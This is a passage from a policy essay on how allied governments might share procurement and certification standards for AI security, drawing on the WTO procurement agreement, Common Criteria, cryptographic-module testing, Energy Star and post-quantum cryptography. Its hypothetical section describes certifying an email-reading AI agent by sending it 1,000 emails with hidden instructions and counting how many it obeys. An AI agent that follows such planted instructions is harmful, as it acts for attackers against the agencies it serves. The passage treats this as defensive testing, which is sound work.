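The agreement does not require mutual recognition. Britain must treat a Canadian supplier as well as a British one, but it can make both take a British test. A test that three allies wrote for themselves would probably not count as an international standard unless a body such as ISO adopted it. The agreement also covers only the agencies each member has listed, and only purchases above a certain value, which leaves out the cheap AI subscriptions that city employees buy with a government card. Members can also exempt whole categories, as Canada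 has done for contracts it sets aside for small and minority-owned businesses (Grier, 2026, *Canada Embraces Buy Canadian Procurement Policies*).

The security exception lets a member take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms or anything else indispensable for national security. The words "it considers" leave much of the judgment to the government. A government could easily apply the exception to a model for military planning, but not to a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. Another exception allows measures necessary for public safety, provided they are not a disguised restriction on trade. Allies that wanted to reserve ordinary civilian AI contracts for their own companies would therefore have trouble defending the restriction to other members.

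The agreement has just over 20 parties, counting the European Union and its 27 member states as one. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* (2024) cites a WTO estimate that the agreement covers more than $1.7 trillion of purchases. India and Brazil are not parties. China and Russia are negotiating to join, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement*.

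Because China has not joined the agreement, it has no right to equal treatment under it. A member could reject a Chinese developer whose model had passed every test, and the agreement does not require China to open its own contracts or base them on international standards. China last made a new offer on market access in 2019. One obstacle to its joining has been its demand for the transitional protections that the agreement reserves for developing countries. *WTO Procurement Agreement Modest Developments in 2025*, a post on Grier's blog Perspectives on Trade, reports that in September 2025 China said it would no longer seek new treatment of this kind in WTO negotiations. Even if China joined, other members could use the security exception to keep its AI out of their most sensitive systems.

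### Common Criteria: recognizing each other's certificates

The Common Criteria grew out of the Orange Book and its European and Canadian counterparts. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's certificates. About 30 countries now take part, though some only accept certificates and don't issue them.

A supplier hires a private laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Members also review each other's certification bodies every few years, because a buyer in Canada has to rely on the work of officials in Germany.

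At first, members recognized evaluations up to the fourth of seven levels. The level showed how thoroughly evaluators had examined a product, not how well it resisted attack, and suppliers had wide freedom to choose which security claims evaluators checked. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, but researchers kept finding serious flaws in it. The evaluation had assumed a cooperative, well-managed group of users, an assumption that doesn't fit the internet.

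In September 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now have to recognize a certificate only if the evaluation goes no higher than level 2 or follows a "collaborative protection profile", a shared list of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a firewall. Governments, suppliers and laboratories write these profiles together. The members wanted faster evaluations with results they could compare, since laboratories in different countries had been examining similar products in different ways. Some European countries kept recognizing each other's more demanding evaluations, especially for smart cards.

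The arrangement has spared suppliers many duplicate evaluations, but its effect on security is much less clear. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the American part of the scheme lacked good measures of its effectiveness. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still accepts them from other members.

Governments trying this for AI would do better to start with one narrow product type than with "secure AI" in general. Laboratories in several countries could probably run the same tests on an agent that reads email and get similar results, but they would have much more trouble agreeing whether a general-purpose model was safe.

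### Cryptographic modules: one program run by two governments

The United States and Canada set up a joint program in 1995 to test cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and creates keys. Accredited private laboratories do the testing, and NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency review the results and issue a single certificate. US agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive but unclassified information, so suppliers have a strong reason to apply. The current American standard for these modules takes its main requirements from an ISO standard.

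An early survey by the program is unusually direct evidence that outside testing finds problems. The laboratories found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules, and nearly all the modules had documentation errors. The suppliers had expected these products to pass. The survey is old, however, and cannot measure how many flaws the laboratories missed.

Security evaluations have missed at least one serious flaw. In 2017 researchers found that software in some Infineon security chips created encryption keys that an attacker could break. Products with these chips had passed both cryptographic-module testing and Common Criteria evaluations. The flaw forced Estonia to block the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. When many buyers rely on the same certification, a flaw it misses can affect all of them.

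The program has also been slow, and some suppliers have waited more than a year for a certificate. If a supplier fixes a flaw, the new version may need its own validation. An agency then has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a fixed one that does not yet satisfy the purchasing rule. This problem would be worse with AI products because their developers change them far more often.

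A government also has to trust its partners' motives. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted a random-number generator with a weakness the agency could exploit. The generator was in both NIST and ISO standards, and NIST withdrew its recommendation the next year. An intelligence agency can know the most about defending AI systems and still want a way into its allies' systems.

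### Energy Star: a shared label without shared checks

Energy Star is a voluntary label for efficient products that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1992. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met its requirements, with some exceptions. The federal government was the world's largest computer buyer, and adding a sleep mode cost manufacturers little, so they had no good reason to build a separate government version. By the end of the decade, most new computers and nearly all new monitors and printers in the United States qualified. The order was probably not the only cause, since customers also saved on electricity and laptop makers had already developed much of the technology.

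The European Union adopted the same label and specifications for office equipment under an agreement with the United States that took effect in 2001. A 2008 EU regulation then required central governments to ask for equipment at least as efficient as those specifications in larger contracts. For about a decade, public buyers in the EU and the United States used a common standard, which is close to combining Newman's two recommendations.

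The Energy Star label was weak because manufacturers certified their own products. In 2010 GAO investigators submitted 20 fake products and got the label for 15 of them, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The EPA responded by requiring outside certification from 2011. The EU kept self-declaration, which manufacturers could no longer use to sell under the label in the United States. The US-EU agreement on the label expired in February 2018, and the two sides did not renew it.

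Energy efficiency is also much easier to check than AI security. Anyone can plug a printer into a meter, the result will be about the same next year, and nobody is trying to make the printer use more power. Two governments could not keep a common method for checking printers, so allies should settle how they will check AI security before they announce a common label.

### Post-quantum cryptography: an open contest with purchasing deadlines

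A large enough quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose replacements. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete, and researchers around the world spent years trying to break them. In 2022 a researcher broke one version of Rainbow, a finalist, over a weekend on a laptop. Later that year two other researchers broke SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour. Because NIST had not yet standardized either, no government had required anyone to buy them.

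NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Many of the designers worked in Europe, which probably made their algorithms easier for other countries to accept than an NSA algorithm would have been. The British, Canadian and Australian cybersecurity agencies recommend algorithms from the set.

In 2022, the NSA had already announced purchasing deadlines for US national security systems. New purchases must support the new algorithms from January 1, 2027, with some exceptions. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support them, and use of the algorithms becomes mandatory a year later. Suppliers therefore had more than four years' notice of the first deadline.

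Allies have set different deadlines for replacing older public-key algorithms. Australia wants organizations to stop using them by the end of 2030, while Britain aims to finish replacing them by 2035. A company selling to both has to meet the earlier deadline for Australia and may face years of slower demand from Britain. China began its own search for new algorithms in 2025, so choosing algorithms through an open contest does not guarantee a worldwide standard.

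The program faced an unexpected test in December 2026. On December 2 the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Three days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

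The episode supports preparing early. If governments had waited for a working quantum computer before choosing replacements, buyers would have had no finished standard to switch to when the danger came from AI instead. NIST took eight years to go from its call for proposals to the first standards, and nobody could have done that work in the few days between the two announcements.

But adoption lagged behind the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own switch to the new algorithms, but only to the first half of 2027, nearly three years after NIST published the standards. The NSA's deadline for new purchases was still four weeks away and would not cover equipment already in use. Governments were also partly lucky, since they had prepared for a different threat. AI could find weaknesses in the new algorithms too, so buyers should require products whose cryptography they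 can replace again without buying new equipment. Until the companies name the affected algorithms, outsiders cannot tell how much harm the early work prevented.

### One developer and three governments

Suppose Britain, Canada and Japan agree on two conditions for buying AI agents that read email. The supplier must report a serious security incident to all three governments within 72 hours. The agent must also pass a test in which a laboratory sends it 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions. It passes if it follows the instructions in no more than four of them, which gives the governments at least 95 percent confidence that attacks of this kind succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

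A Canadian developer applies to a laboratory in Canada. The dates and results below are invented.

| Day | Event | Successful attacks out of 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Canadian laboratory tests version 1 | 3 | Canada certifies it, and all three governments can buy it |
| 120 | Same laboratory tests version 2, which can use more tools | 23 | Agencies stay on version 1 |
| 135 | British laboratory repeats the test at the developer's request | 19 | The failure stands |
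| 165 | Canadian laboratory tests a corrected version 2 | 2 | Canada certifies it, and agencies can upgrade |

The developer pays for four tests. If each government had tested all three versions itself, it would have paid for nine.

Britain and Japan have to trust the first certificate even though Canada would like its own company to succeed. They could send observers to the laboratory or repeat a few tests each year without warning. But they should not treat every disagreement as cheating. An agent that obeys 0.3 percent of the attacks on average would pass this test about 82 percent of the time, so two honest laboratories would disagree about 30 percent of the time.

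Because an agent can pass by chance, developers also have a reason to try the test in several countries. An agent with a true rate of 1 percent has about a 3 percent chance of passing once, but more than an 8 percent chance of passing at least once in three countries. The governments would need a shared record of every attempt, including the failures.

Suppose that on day 60 a thief uses a stolen password to read a British agency's prompts. The developer reports this to all three governments within 72 hours, before it has fixed the flaw. Britain now has to trust Canadian and Japanese intelligence not to exploit the flaw, and both governments not to leak it. The developer could help by describing the method of attack in its report without revealing which British office was affected or what it had asked.

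When version 2 fails on day 120, Canada might want to give its company time to fix the problem before telling anyone. The laboratory should therefore send the result to all three governments at once. The contracts also have to keep version 1 available. Otherwise the developer could withdraw it on day 121, and agencies would have to choose between an insecure agent and none. A requirement to keep version 1 running for 90 days after a failed test would cover the 45 days this developer needs.

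The test emails are the hardest thing to share. They have to stay secret from the developer, but if each government also keeps its emails secret from the others, none can check whether its partners' tests are too easy. As a compromise, each government could run a third of the attacks itself through a controlled connection and share only the number that succeeded. This would require less trust than sharing the emails, but more staff.

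### Governments that prefer domestic suppliers

A certificate does not oblige anyone to buy the certified product. In the White House's *Restoring Reciprocity in Government Procurement* (2026), President Trump directed agencies on September 16, 2026, to remove all products of Canadian origin from federal procurement. The order responded to Canada's "Buy Canadian" policy, which gives Canadian companies priority in large federal purchases. Canada had adopted that policy after American trade restrictions. The order affects access to more than $280 billion a year in purchases that the United States had opened under the WTO agreement, according to The Canadian Press' *Trump signs order to remove Canadian goods from federal procurement* (2026), though it was not immediately clear which goods would be affected.

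The US and Canadian governments still jointly certify cryptographic modules. A Canadian company could pass a test that the US government helps run and still be unable to sell the product to a US agency. Technical cooperation can evidently survive a trade war, but suppliers have less reason to pay for a certificate if it no longer lets them sell in the other country.

Countries that long criticized buy-local policies are now adopting their own, according to Perspectives on Trade. The European Commission proposed new procurement rules in September 2026 with provisions for "European preference". China's commerce ministry expressed grave concern, according to *China urges EU to revise rules of procurement* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. A Chinese business chamber in Europe objected even to voluntary preferences, warning that they could exclude Chinese companies when combined with other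 EU laws, according to *Chinese chamber opposes EU’s proposed public procurement regulations which exclude Chinese companies* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

The WTO agreement may also lose the United States, its largest national buyer. According to Perspectives on Trade, a White House report in April 2025 recommended that the United States renegotiate the agreement or, "if unsuccessful, withdraw". USTR did not announce a withdrawal in its press releases from January to mid-November 2026. If the United States withdrew, the agreement would no longer require American agencies to base specifications on international standards, though they could still choose to.

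When governments prefer domestic suppliers, they weaken the commercial case for a common standard more than the security case. If Canada and the United States each bought only domestic AI but required the same protections, agencies in both countries would still be safer, but neither country could add the other's spending to its own when bargaining with a supplier. Most countries have no leading developer of their own. For a country like New Zealand, accepting a trusted foreign security certificate is more practical than waiting for a domestic developer.

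### Secret results, short-lived certificates and outsiders

A detailed test report helps buyers see what to fix, but attackers can use it to find weaknesses. Governments could publish whether a product passed and share the details only with each other. That works well for their own agencies, but a rejected supplier has little basis for an appeal and other buyers can't judge how demanding the test was. Tillipman's proposal to publish the testing method and keep only the classified details secret would solve most of these problems.

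Certificates under the older schemes can last five years, which is far too long for an AI model, so agencies would depend on quick retests. Suppose a developer updates its model every 120 days. If each retest takes 12 days, agencies can use a certified current version 90 percent of the time, but if it takes 60 days, they can do so only half the time. Allies that want a common standard will have to pay for fast laboratories as well as agree on its wording.

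Countries should also keep the technical details out of the trade treaty. Members of the WTO agreement were supposed to start negotiating improvements three years after the revised version took effect in 2014. According to Perspectives on Trade, they had taken no action by the end of 2025. A separate arrangement could let technical staff update the AI tests every few months without reopening the treaty.

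A group of allies that sets a shared security standard will exclude someone, but it can choose how. It could let any company take the test and any country accept the certificates without running a laboratory, as many Common Criteria members do. Barring a supplier because of its nationality would then be a separate decision that each government would have to justify. China and Russia have published national versions of the Common Criteria without joining the recognition arrangement, so a public standard can spread even where governments do not trust each other's certificates.

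American trade policy favors a more closed approach. In a recent agreement with the United States, Taiwan promised to bar goods and services from certain outside countries from the central government purchases that its trade commitments cover. According to Perspectives on Trade's *US Reciprocal Trade Framework Agreements Procurement*, the ban does not apply to the least developed countries or to members of the WTO procurement agreement. A similar exemption in an AI arrangement would help poor countries sell to the group, but only if someone also helped their companies pay for testing.

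If allied governments refused even to test Chinese models, they could strengthen a rival standard. Chinese developers would have no reason to meet the allied requirements, and countries that buy from them might adopt a Chinese scheme instead. Testing the models would give other buyers a fair comparison, provided they trusted the laboratory, and would not oblige an allied army to use them.

### What allied governments have proposed

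The US and British governments do not appear to have publicly proposed a shared AI security requirement for their contracts. The two countries' AI institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together. In a September 2025 technology deal, the governments promised more work on AI measurement and standards, but the US paused the deal that December in a trade dispute. Neither agreement required agencies to reject products that failed a test.

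Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have jointly advised organizations on how to deploy AI systems securely and protect the data those systems use. Each government could write this advice into its contracts, but it would have to turn the recommendations into requirements that a laboratory or auditor can check.

Four governments came closer to a shared standard for ordinary software. In May 2023, Australia, India, Japan and the United States published joint principles for secure software that covered government procurement as well as development. They left each country to put the principles into its own rules. When the White House budget office withdrew its software attestation rule, the other three governments had no way under the principles to stop it.

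The G20 innovation ministers did not propose a common purchasing standard in September 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the Miami summit, and governments could use them as a common basis for purchasing if they contain tests and not just principles.

Incident reporting would be the easiest place to start, because governments could agree on rules for it without building a laboratory or sharing secret attacks. But national rules already differ. GSA's drafts set a 72-hour deadline, while the British cyber defense bill would set a 24-hour deadline for serious attacks. A company covered by both could always meet the shorter deadline, but it would still have to file two reports and apply two definitions of "serious".
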